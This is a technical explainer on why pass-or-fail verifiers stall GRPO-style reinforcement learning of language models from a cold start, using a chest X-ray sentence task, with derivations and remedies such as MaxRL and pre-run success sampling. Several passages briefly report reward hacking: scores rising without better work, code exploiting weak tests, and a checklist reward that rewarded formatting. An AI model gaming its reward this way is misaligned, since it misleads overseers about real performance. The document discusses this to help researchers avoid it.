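# Why Pass-or-Fail Verifiers Stall Reinforcement Learning from a Cold Start in Generation Tasks, and the Remedies Tried

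## Background: training a model with a pass-or-fail verifier

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks where a computer can check the answer. The model makes several attempts at a task, a checker marks each attempt right or wrong, and the training algorithm makes the right ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Developers have used it mostly for mathematics and programming. Because the algorithm relies on differences between attempts, the model learns nothing when every attempt fails. This problem is worst when the answer is a whole piece of text, such as an image caption or a medical report, and the model has had no earlier training on that kind of text.

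Suppose a model receives a chest X-ray and must write one sentence stating the finding. In this invented example, the radiologist's sentence is "Small left pleural effusion, no pneumothorax", meaning a little fluid around the left lung and no air leaked into the chest cavity. In *S-GRPO*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a similar task, writing short diagnostic descriptions from the images in OpenI, a collection of 6,423 chest X-rays with radiologists' reports.

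### Policy, rollout, verifier, reward

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over outputs for a given prompt. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called the *policy*, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. A *rollout* is one complete output sampled from the policy during training, here one sentence about one X-ray. A second rollout for the same image may differ. The *verifier* is the program or model that scores a rollout, and the score is the *reward*, which is 1 or 0 if the verifier is binary. The *reference answer* is a known good output against which the verifier can compare the rollout, here the radiologist's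 sentence.

The most common way to use a reference answer does without a verifier. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of the reference answer token by token, by minimising this loss:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x,\, y^*_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the image with its instruction and $y^*$ is the reference answer, $T$ tokens long. If the model gives "left" a probability of 0.9 after "Small", the loss for that token is 0.11, but if it gives "left" a probability of 0.02, the loss is 3.9. At every position the model receives the reference text up to that point, even if it would have written something quite different.

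Reinforcement learning starts from the model's own output. The simplest version, the REINFORCE algorithm of 1992, moves the weights along this gradient, which Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, give in almost the same notation:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

$J$ is the average reward the policy earns. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction to move the weights to make output $y$ more likely, and the reward $r$ scales that move. With a 1/0 reward, only passing outputs contribute to the update.

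*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, puts the formulas for SFT and reinforcement learning into one scheme. Each method updates the weights to change the probability of some text, and a coefficient scales the change. In SFT the text comes from a dataset and the coefficient is always 1, while in reinforcement learning the text comes from the policy and the coefficient depends on the reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, draws a related contrast between SFT, which updates the model per token, and reinforcement learning from human preferences, which tunes whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid. The source of the text matters most for the stall, because reinforcement learning can act only on sentences the model has already produced, whereas SFT can teach it sentences it would never have written.

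### GRPO, step by step

Most of the work on this problem uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. The standard algorithm before it, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), compares each reward with the prediction of a second network, typically about as large as the policy. GRPO drops the second network, which saves a good deal of memory, and instead compares each reward with the average for several rollouts sampled from the same prompt. The *TRL documentation*, which covers Hugging Face's widely used training library, divides the method into four steps: generating the outputs, computing the advantages, estimating the distance from a reference model, and computing the loss.

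First the algorithm samples a group of $G$ outputs for one prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question, and Yan and colleagues used 5. Suppose $G$ is 8 and the verifier passes three of the eight sentences about our X-ray.

| Rollout | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small left pleural effusion, no pneumothorax. | 1 | 0.625 | 1.29 |
| There is a small effusion on the left and no pneumothorax. | 1 | 0.625 | 1.29 |
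| Minor left-sided pleural fluid without pneumothorax. | 1 | 0.625 | 1.29 |
| Small right pleural effusion, no pneumothorax. | 0 | −0.375 | −0.77 |
| Large left pleural effusion, no pneumothorax. | 0 | −0.375 | −0.77 |
| Small left pleural effusion, no pneumothorax, enlarged heart. | 0 | −0.375 | −0.77 |
| No acute abnormality. | 0 | −0.375 | −0.77 |
| Frontal chest X-ray of an adult. | 0 | −0.375 | −0.77 |

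The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.375 \times 0.625} \approx 0.484$. Subtract the mean from each reward, divide by the standard deviation, and the result is the rollout's *advantage*, the signed weight it gets in the update:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward and $s_r$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. Failing sentences are now pushed down, and the total downward push equals the total upward push (three times 1.29 equals five times 0.77, up to rounding). The advantages also no longer depend on the size of the reward for a pass, so a reward of 10 would give the same advantages as a reward of 1.

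Two things in the table are worth a second look. The sentence that is wrong only about the side gets exactly the same advantage as the one that reports no finding at all, since the verifier gave both a 0. And the advantage applies to the whole sentence. As Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, point out, GRPO with a reward for the outcome alone scales every token by the same number, so the sixth sentence takes a penalty on "small left pleural effusion" along with the one on "enlarged heart". Over many groups this should partly wash out, because the correct words also turn up in passing sentences. That requires some passing sentences. (Had all eight failed, every advantage would be zero.)

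Next comes the update, which maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ is the probability of rollout $i$ under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. (*DeepSeekMath* computes the ratio token by token; Yan and colleagues write it for the whole output.) The ratio starts at 1 and changes as the algorithm makes several small updates from one batch of rollouts. *Clipping* limits the effect of each batch. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, once a passing sentence has become 20% more likely than it was at sampling, its term stays constant at 1.2 × 1.29 and contributes no gradient. A failing sentence stops contributing once it is 20% less likely. If a failing sentence has become more likely, the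 minimum keeps the unclipped term, so the update still lowers its probability at full strength.

The effect of clipping depends on the training set-up. *DeepSeekMath* made a single update per batch of samples, so the ratio was still 1 and there was nothing to clip. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's later report on its reasoning models, describes splitting each round of samples into 16 mini-batches and training on them in turn. One stage used a very loose $\varepsilon$ of 10 because, according to the report, a low value cut off the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance.

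The last term is the *KL penalty*, which is meant to keep the policy from drifting toward odd text that happens to score well. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. Here it compares the policy with the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model, usually from the start of training. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. $\beta$ was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, 0.01 for Yan and colleagues and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*, which also replaced the reference with a newer copy every 400 steps. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits the penalty.

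### Why people choose pass or fail

GRPO does not require a binary reward. *DeepSeekMath* used it with a learned reward model, a neural network trained to estimate how good an answer is. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open family of language models, introduced the name RLVR for training that replaces the reward model with a verification function, which gives a fixed reward if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

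The first advantage of such a function is that it is easy to define. For school mathematics, it extracts the final number and compares it with the known answer. For programming, it runs the tests. Nobody has to collect human ratings, train a scoring model, or retrain that model when the policy changes.

The second advantage of pass-or-fail verifiers is that they resist *reward hacking*, in which training raises the score without improving the work. The *DeepSeek-R1* team didn't use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen reward hacking with them in large runs. For the same reason, it used preference-based reward models, which were for general helpfulness, only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. When Agrawal and colleagues trained a model on mathematics directly with the combined scores of a model that grades reasoning steps, those scores rose while the verifier's pass rate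 stayed flat. In *Tulu 3*, adding a reward model's scores to the verifier's made results on a mathematics test noisier and worse.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) holds that the only failure left with a deterministic verifier is outputs that pass without being correct, such as code that exploits weak tests. That failure can take many forms. *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking* (2026) describes a 1/0 reward for a model that writes checklists of X-ray findings. The reward counted malformed checklists as wrong, and this seemingly harmless rule ended up rewarding the model for formatting.

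The argument also weakens in the X-ray example, because no simple rule can decide whether "minor left-sided pleural fluid" matches "small left pleural effusion", so the verifier has to be a language model. Yan and colleagues used a fairly small one, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to compare each rollout with the reference answer and return a similarity score. They turned scores of 0.9 or more into 1 and everything else into 0. Checked against GPT-5.5, its judgments were 94% accurate in groups where no rollout passed, rising to 100% in groups where all did. Su and colleagues found that two much larger models, given an expert's reference answer, closely agreed on which answers were right, with chance-corrected scores above 0.86 in mathematics and 0.88 across college subjects. This is encouraging, though two language models can make the same mistakes. A learned verifier with a reference answer is probably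 harder to fool than one that rates quality from scratch, but it can still be fooled.

### What "strict" means when the answer is a text

A binary verifier is *strict* when it gives 1 for full success and 0 for everything else. Strictness matters little on a multiple-choice question. The science questions in *DeepSeek-R1* had four to eight options, so blind guessing passes between an eighth and a quarter of the time. The X-ray sentence has to get several things right: that there is fluid, which side, how much, that there is no pneumothorax, and that nothing else is wrong. If an untrained model got each of the five right half the time, independently, it would pass about 3% of the time. The one-half is made up and real errors are not independent, but each further requirement still lowers the success rate.

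A long output does not by itself make a task this strict. A mathematics rollout can contain thousands of tokens of reasoning, but the verifier checks only the final answer. In the X-ray task, the whole output is the answer. Code, another common RLVR task, falls between these two because the whole program has to work, but any program that passes the tests is accepted.

RLVR was first developed on tasks with very short answers. Su and colleagues found that reference answers average 1 word in GSM8K and 1.3 words in MATH, the two standard mathematics datasets, against 34 to 54 words in their own collection of school mathematics questions. Only 60.3% of the mathematics problems and 45.4% of the mixed-subject questions they analysed had a single-term numerical answer that a rule could check. The *DeepSeek-R1* team left mathematical proofs out of its training data because their correctness is hard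 to determine. Some researchers working on chest X-rays have replaced the single verdict with graded rewards. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) rewards the overlap between the predicted and true lists of abnormalities, and *SDR* (2026) rewards closeness in meaning between the sentences of two reports.

### Two meanings of "cold start"

The term "cold start" causes confusion in this literature. Yan and colleagues use it for reinforcement learning that begins from a model with no supervised training on the task, so the model may never produce an acceptable answer by itself. This report uses the term only in that sense.

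Many model reports use "cold start" to describe the remedy rather than the problem. In *DeepSeek-R1*, "cold-start data" means a few thousand worked examples used to fine-tune the model before reinforcement learning. The paper also describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which skipped that step and so had a cold start in Yan and colleagues' sense. It did not stall. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the starting accuracy was high enough to give reinforcement learning plenty of successes to build on. The team added the worked examples to the later model for reasons it calls "primarily product-driven", chiefly that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, and not to overcome sparse rewards.

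The second usage also appears in radiology. *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes three stages: SFT, then "Cold-Start SFT" to teach a reasoning format, then GRPO. This extends the common two-stage pipeline of SFT followed by reinforcement learning. The model has been through two rounds of supervised training before GRPO begins, so reinforcement learning has a very warm start.

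## Why the gradient vanishes when every attempt fails

Suppose now that all eight sentences about the X-ray fail. Every reward is 0, so the group mean is 0, and so is each reward minus the mean. The standard deviation is 0 too. That would make the advantage 0/0, but implementations add a small constant to the denominator, and the result is 0 for every rollout. The update weights each rollout's gradient by its advantage, so the verifier contributes

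$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} 0 \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) = 0$$

Tang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice*, reach the same result after leaving out clipping and the KL penalty. Clipping makes no difference, because both terms inside the minimum are zero whatever the ratio. The KL penalty has no gradient at the start, because the policy and the reference policy are identical and the divergence is at its minimum. A first batch of all-fail groups therefore leaves the weights unchanged, apart from weight decay if the optimiser uses it. Later, if successes on other prompts have moved the policy, the penalty pulls it back toward the reference even when the verifier contributes no gradient. Agrawal and colleagues warn that this pull can make the policy drift, or even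 unlearn, on hard prompts.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from training runs, describes one in which the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. Every group failed outright because the task was far beyond the base model, not because of a bug.

### How often a group teaches nothing

The rollouts in a group are independent samples. If one rollout passes with probability $p$, all $G$ fail with probability $(1-p)^G$ and all $G$ pass with probability $p^G$. An all-pass group has zero advantages too, which does little harm because the model can already do the task. A group therefore gives no signal with probability

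$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

If the success rate is 1 in 1,000 and each group has eight samples, a group has no success with probability $0.999^8 \approx 0.992$, so only 0.8% of groups contain one. A batch of 128 prompts, or 1,024 sentences, has about one such group on average, and 36% of batches have none. In a group with one success, the success gets an advantage of $\sqrt{7}$, or 2.65, and each failure gets −0.38, so the trainer learns almost entirely from that one sentence.

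The same formula gives the share of groups with mixed rewards, and so with some signal, for other values:

| Success rate $p$ | $G=4$ | $G=8$ | $G=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 99.2% | ~100% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 7.7% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.08% | 0.64% |

For small $p$, the share of useful groups is roughly $Gp$, so it grows only about in proportion to the number of rollouts per group. At $p = 0.001$, going from 8 rollouts to 64 takes eight times as much generation and multiplies the useful share by a little under eight.

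Because prompts differ in difficulty, more groups give no signal than the average success rate suggests. If a model always passes half its prompts and never passes the other half, its average success rate is 50%. The formula applied to that average predicts that 0.8% of groups of eight will give no signal, but in fact no group gives any. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* that the true no-signal rate is never lower than the formula's value at the average $p$. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with groups of four and logged 800 groups from one run. Of these, 69% gave no signal (55% all-fail, 14.5% all-pass), whereas the formula predicts 32% for the model's starting accuracy of about 25%.

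Their other figure, 90% for groups of two, looks inflated. If only 80% of pairs really agreed, estimating each prompt's success rate from its two rollouts and putting those estimates (0, ½ or 1) into the formula would give exactly 90%.

One pass through the training data may only slightly reduce the share of prompts that earn no reward. When Agrawal and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO for one epoch, that share fell from 45.6% to 39.9% on MATH, and from 82.9% to 78.2% on the harder DAPO-MATH. In *Train Less, Learn More*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that more than 35% of questions had no correct rollout in runs with 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models. They also note that if every attempt fails on a fraction $p_0$ of prompts, keeping the same number of prompts with a success takes $1/(1-p_0)$ times as many, or five times as many when $p_0$ is 80%. These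 measurements all come from mathematics problems, and the models had seen a great deal of mathematics before reinforcement learning began.

### The factor p in the gradient

So far the trouble looks like bad luck in sampling, which enough rollouts would cure. That is only part of it. For a single prompt and a 1/0 verifier, the average reward $J$ is simply the success rate $p$, the total probability of all outputs that pass. Differentiating that sum, and using the fact that $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, gives

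$$\nabla_\theta\, p = \sum_{y \text{ passes}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = p \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big|\, y \text{ passes}\big]$$

Statisticians call $\nabla\log\pi$ the score function (it has nothing to do with the verifier's score). So the gradient of the expected reward is $p$ times the average score function over successes, an identity that Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, states in nearly this form. Write $\mu$ for the average. It is the direction that makes passing outputs more likely, and it need not shrink when successes are rare. At $p = 0.001$, though, the gradient is a thousandth of $\mu$. An unbiased estimator is one whose average over many samples equals the true gradient, so here its target is that thousandth. More rollouts make the estimate less noisy without making the target any larger. (The same limit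 holds for rollouts that the model generates with part of the answer in view, if importance ratios correct for the hint, as a later section explains.)

The gradient estimate is also noisy. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) puts the variance of a one-rollout estimate at about $p(1-p)$ times the squared length of the score function. The signal is proportional to $p$ and the noise to $\sqrt{p}$, so at $p = 0.001$ the noise is about 32 times the signal, and averaging the noise down to the size of the signal takes on the order of $1/p$ rollouts. The same paper says a confidently wrong policy is in a "spurious local optimum". "Plateau" would be a better word, because a language model gives every output some probability, so the gradient is tiny but not zero.

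Partial credit for a fallback response does not remove the plateau. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) analyses a policy with three outcomes: success, an error, and a fallback response that earns a smaller reward than success. The length of the gradient is at most a constant times the probability of avoiding an error, so the gradient still vanishes when nearly every rollout is an error.

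This problem is older than GRPO. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that for any bounded reward, the gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the 2/3 power of the reward's standard deviation. With a 1/0 reward the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so at $p = 0.001$ their bound is still about a tenth of the constant, and the exact identity above is much tighter. But their theorem also covers graded rewards. If all the outputs a model is likely to produce get about the same mediocre score, the gradient vanishes just as it does when they all get 0.

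Their best evidence that sampling is not the only problem comes from experiments that didn't use it. They chose classification tasks with few possible labels, so they could compute the exact expected gradient by checking the reward of every label. They first trained small networks on images and sentence pairs to spread their probability over several labels per example, then changed the task so that for some examples the only rewarded label was one the network had learned to give little probability. Reinforcement learning with exact gradients failed to reach a high reward on those examples in reasonable time. It did well on the examples whose rewarded label already had some probability, and supervised training did well on both kinds.

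Raising the learning rate did not make up for a small gradient when Razin and colleagues tried it on NarrativeQA, where a model answers questions about stories in free text. The default setting reached an average training reward of 0.101, while learning rates 10, 100 and 1,000 times higher reached 0.053 at best. Sampling at higher temperature, which makes outputs more random, and adding a bonus for randomness to the training objective did no better than the default. The learning rate multiplies the gradient of the whole batch, so easy prompts still contribute far more to the update than hard ones. Adam, the usual optimiser, doesn't correct this because it also rescales the batch gradient and not each prompt's share of it.

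### A critic, or any other baseline

The exact zero in an all-fail group comes from subtracting the group's average from each reward. PPO instead subtracts the prediction of a second network, the critic. If the critic predicts 0.05 and all eight rollouts fail, each gets an advantage of −0.05, so the weights still change.

On average, though, this movement leads nowhere new. The probabilities of all outputs add up to 1, so the score function averages to zero over all outputs, and subtracting any number $b$ chosen before the rollout leaves the expected gradient unchanged:

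$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta\, p = p\,\mu$$

The critic learns from the same rewards, so after enough failures it will predict values close to 0, and the advantages will then be close to 0 too. Razin and colleagues prove that PPO's clipped objective has the same vanishing gradient, and that the match is exact at the start of each round of updates.

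A critic can also value a half-written answer by estimating the chance that the policy will complete it successfully. If that chance is zero everywhere, no step raises or lowers it, so the good steps in a failed attempt get no credit. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested this with VinePPO, which replaces the critic with extra rollouts from intermediate points. The task was to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given tip, with ten branches of ten nodes each, and their 1.5-billion-parameter model never found it. VinePPO stayed at zero success, even though they trained it about five times as long as a plain GRPO variant, which also failed. On a small graph with three branches of three nodes, where the model began at about 20% success, both methods learned the task and VinePPO needed fewer iterations. A learned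 critic is usually a rougher estimate than extra rollouts, so I would not expect it to rescue a run that VinePPO could not.

Nie and colleagues tested a fixed baseline of ½, which after doubling gives every success +1 and every failure −1, regardless of the rest of the group. Every all-fail group then produces an update that makes its eight failures less likely, and they prove that this raises the success rate on average. But the effect is small when successes are rare. Since the score function averages to zero over all outputs, its average over failures is $-\frac{p}{1-p}\mu$, where $\mu$ is its average over successes. At $p = 0.001$, pushing down a failure therefore gives, on average, about a thousandth of the push toward success that one real success would give. The rest of the update moves probability from one wrong output to another.

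In their main experiment, the fixed rule reached 73.8% on GSM8K with groups of four, against 28.4% for the group average and 25.5% before training. I doubt that this gain tells us much about a true cold start. In a separate check with random sampling and up to 512 tokens per answer, the same untrained model got 81.4% of 200 questions right at the first attempt, so its low starting score probably reflects answer format or a length limit more than an inability to solve the problems. With groups of eight the gap narrowed to 85.8% against 81.7%, and on the harder MATH-500 test the fixed rule did worse, at 29.3% against 32.3%. Their weakest model, which almost never succeeded on most prompts, gained nothing.

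Giving failures large weights is also risky. Prakash and Buvanesh tried a method that trains the model to succeed at least once in several attempts and weights failures more heavily as the failure rate approaches 1. The model's outputs degenerated into repeated characters. A stronger KL penalty stopped that, but the model still learned nothing.

### Why long outputs make p small

A success rate of 1 in 1,000 may sound contrived. It takes very little to get there when the verifier judges a whole text. Call a token acceptable if a passing text can still follow from it, and suppose that the X-ray sentence has 40 tokens, each acceptable with probability 0.9. Then

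$$p = 0.9^{40} \approx 0.015$$

or 1.5%. With 0.8 instead of 0.9 it is 0.013%, over a hundred times lower. In groups of eight, the share of groups with a success falls from 11% to about 0.1%. Turned around, a 200-token report needs each token to be acceptable 97.7% of the time just to pass once in a hundred attempts.

The risk of error varies from token to token and depends on earlier tokens, which the calculation ignores. Most words in a radiology sentence are nearly automatic once the writer has settled on the finding, and the risk is concentrated in a few words such as "left" or "no". Errors also cluster. A model that has recognised the effusion will tend to get several later words right, which makes $p$ higher than the product of the average token probabilities. But one wrong decision at the start can ruin the output, however short it is. On NarrativeQA and on ToTTo, where the task is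 to describe a table in one sentence, Razin and colleagues found that the pretrained model often just continued the input text instead of answering.

The success rate $p$ is the total probability of all the sentences that would pass, so it can be moderate even when the exact wording of the reference is extremely unlikely. In the earlier example, three differently worded sentences passed, and many more would have. The probability of the reference sentence is therefore a poor stand-in for $p$. The figures of 1.5% and 0.013% show how quickly $p$ can fall with length, but predicting $p$ for a particular task requires sampling from the model, as the next section describes.

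### The logarithm of the success rate

The factor $p$ comes from the decision to maximise the success rate itself. Maximising its logarithm gives

$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla_\theta\, p = \mu$$

and the factor cancels. To see how much this matters, take a model with a single adjustable number $z$ and let $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Following the gradient of $p$ makes $p$ grow at the rate $p^2(1-p)^2$, and going from 0.001 to 0.5 takes about 1,013 units of time. Following the gradient of $\log p$ makes it grow at the rate $p(1-p)^2$, and the same journey takes about 8. Razin and colleagues prove a separation of this kind for linear models: the time for reinforcement learning grows at least as fast as $1/p$ when $p$ is small, while for supervised fine-tuning it grows no faster than $\ln(1/p)$. SFT escapes the stall because it works with logarithms and has the answer in hand. If the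 verifier accepts the reference answer, the log-probability of that answer can never exceed $\log p$, so raising it raises a floor under $\log p$.

Reinforcement learning has no such answer in hand. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which introduces a method called MaxRL, tries to get at $\log p$ by sampling alone. It starts from a standard series:

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k} \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad \nabla_\theta\log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k}\,\nabla_\theta\,\text{pass@}k$$

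Pass@$k$ is the probability that at least one of $k$ rollouts succeeds, which is $1-(1-p)^k$. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, pass@1. The later terms matter most when success is rare, because 100 attempts may well include a success even when a single attempt would almost certainly fail. MaxRL keeps the first $N$ terms, where $N$ is the number of rollouts per prompt.

The estimator is very simple. Ordinary REINFORCE adds up the score functions of the successful rollouts and divides by $N$. MaxRL divides by the number of successes, $K$, and returns zero if $K$ is 0. One can check what this estimates in two lines. When there is at least one success, the average over successes is $\mu$ in expectation, and that happens with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. The expected update is therefore

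$$\big(1-(1-p)^N\big)\,\mu = \frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}\,\nabla_\theta\, p$$

which is the gradient of the series cut off after $N$ terms. The fraction on the right is the weight that MaxRL puts on a prompt, compared with 1 for ordinary reinforcement learning:

| Objective | Weight on $\nabla p$ | At $p = 0.1$ | At $p = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | $1$ | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, very large groups | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 3.3 | 32 |
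| MaxRL, 8 rollouts | $(1-(1-p)^8)/p$ | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| MaxRL, 64 rollouts | $(1-(1-p)^{64})/p$ | 10.0 | 62 |
| $\log p$ | $1/p$ | 10 | 1,000 |

The GRPO row overstates GRPO's weight, because it assumes groups large enough to measure the standard deviation accurately. With eight rollouts and $p = 0.001$, the weight is about 2.6, the advantage of a lone success. MaxRL is also far from $\log p$ with eight rollouts. It has less than 1% of the full weight, because over 99% of groups contain no success to average. Its updates are rare, but they have the right direction. Reaching most of the full weight takes on the order of $1/p$ rollouts per prompt.

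When some attempts succeed, the reweighting seems to help. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, an image classifier trained on ImageNet with REINFORCE made little progress from its low starting success rate, even with many samples per image. With equally rare successes to learn from, MaxRL came close to ordinary supervised training when given enough rollouts. ImageNet has only 1,000 classes, so random guessing succeeds about once in a thousand tries, while the space of possible captions is vastly larger. In mathematics training with 16 rollouts per prompt, MaxRL produced at least one correct answer on more of the training prompts than GRPO did.

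A fixed number of rollouts still underweights hard prompts, because the factor $1-(1-p)^N$ is smallest for them. *SERA* (2026) therefore gives prompts with low success rates more rollouts and easy ones fewer, keeping the total the same. Zheng instead changes the weight itself, defining a family of objectives with weight $p^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma = 0$ is ordinary reinforcement learning, $\gamma = 1$ is $\log p$, and larger values favour hard prompts even more. In a group of eight with one success, ordinary reinforcement learning multiplies that success's score function by 1/8, MaxRL by 1, and $\gamma = 2$ by 4.5. The best $\gamma$ depends on how noisy the estimate becomes and on what the final test measures, so it need not be 1. Zheng's argument is mathematical, with stylised curves and no training runs, but the point about noise is hard to dispute, because multiplying a lone success's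 contribution by 4.5 multiplies its variance by about 20.

No value of $\gamma$ helps a group without a success, because $\gamma$ only affects the factor that multiplies the direct estimator's sum over successes, and that sum is empty. MaxRL and Zheng's family each have a variant that subtracts the average score function of all the rollouts to reduce noise. In all-fail groups, this would lower the probability of the failed rollouts, much as the fixed ±1 rule does. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* drops the subtraction for those groups and reports that training works better without it, which fits poorly with the gains that Nie and colleagues found from making failures less likely. For its maze-solving experiment, the MaxRL team first gave the model a short round of supervised training so that its starting success rate was not zero.

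## Testing for the problem before and during a run

The success rate $p$ largely determines whether a run will stall, and it can be estimated by sampling from the model before training starts. This test needs no weight updates, so it takes about as much compute as the sampling in a few training steps. It should use the same prompts, verifier, temperature and token limit as the planned run, because changing any of them can change $p$.

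### Counting passes before training

Take a random set of training prompts, sample $N$ outputs for each, and count how many pass. If $c$ of the $N$ outputs pass, the chance that a random group of $G$ of them contains at least one success is

$$1 - \binom{N-c}{G}\bigg/\binom{N}{G}$$

If three of 64 sampled outputs for a prompt pass, a group of eight has an estimated 33% chance of containing at least one success. The average of this estimate over all prompts predicts the share of groups with a success at the start of the run.

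Zero passes do not mean that $p$ is 0. All $N$ outputs fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, so at 95% confidence zero passes rule out only the values of $p$ that make this less than 5%. The highest value left is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

If all 64 attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 4.6%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 31% of groups of eight would contain a success, which is enough for GRPO to learn from.

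| Outputs sampled, all failing | Highest plausible $p$ | Chance of at least one pass if $p$ = 1% | Chance of at least one pass if $p$ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 7.7% | 0.8% |
| 64 | 4.6% | 47% | 6.2% |
| 256 | 1.2% | 92% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | ~100% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | ~100% | 95% |

Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, sampled 64 answers from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, to each of 2,000 competition mathematics problems. The model never solved 147 of them, about 7%. When they sampled those 147 again, 2.2% of groups of eight answers contained a correct one, which corresponds to a success rate of about 0.3% per answer, so the problems were very hard for the model but not impossible. Zhu and Han then ran GRPO on all 2,000 problems for 1,200 steps. The share of the 147 that the model solved at least once in eight tries rose to about 24% in the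 first 300 to 400 steps and then levelled off. Much of that rise probably came from what the model learned on the other problems, which would not have been available in a run on only the hard ones.

The average success rate over all prompts is more useful for predicting a stall than the rate on any single prompt. If 100 prompts are sampled 64 times each and nothing passes, those 6,400 failures limit the average success rate on those prompts to about 0.05%. At that rate, a batch of 128 groups of eight outputs would contain about one success every two steps. Sampling 800 prompts eight times each is a better use of the same 6,400 outputs. If 3% of the dataset is easy for the model, a random sample of 100 prompts will include no easy ones about one time in twenty, while a sample of 800 will almost always include some. Those few prompts may be all the run has to learn from at first.

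All of this assumes independent outputs. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, describes software that silently set the temperature to 0 when asked for a single output. The model then gives its most likely answer every time, so failing 64 such requests is no more evidence than failing one.

### Finding out why the outputs fail

A success rate near zero may reflect the model's limited ability, but it can also come from a low token limit, a faulty verifier or an unfamiliar output format, which are all much easier to fix.

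The token limit is the easiest to check, by counting the outputs it cut off. Verma's first run on Countdown, a puzzle of combining given numbers to reach a target, cut off every output at 256 tokens, so none could pass. With a limit of 1,024, the share cut off fell to about 3%, and the reward reached 2.96 out of roughly 3.

The effect can be large for strong models too. *MagicBeanStalk* (Lu, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open model from OpenAI, and classed a problem as hard if all eight attempts failed. Raising the token limit from 16K to 64K cut the share of hard problems from 33.1% to 10.6%, so the model was able to solve about two-thirds of the apparently hard problems. (The percentages exclude problems that a smaller model, GPT-5-nano, always solves.) A model writing a one-sentence X-ray finding will rarely reach the limit unless it reasons at length first.

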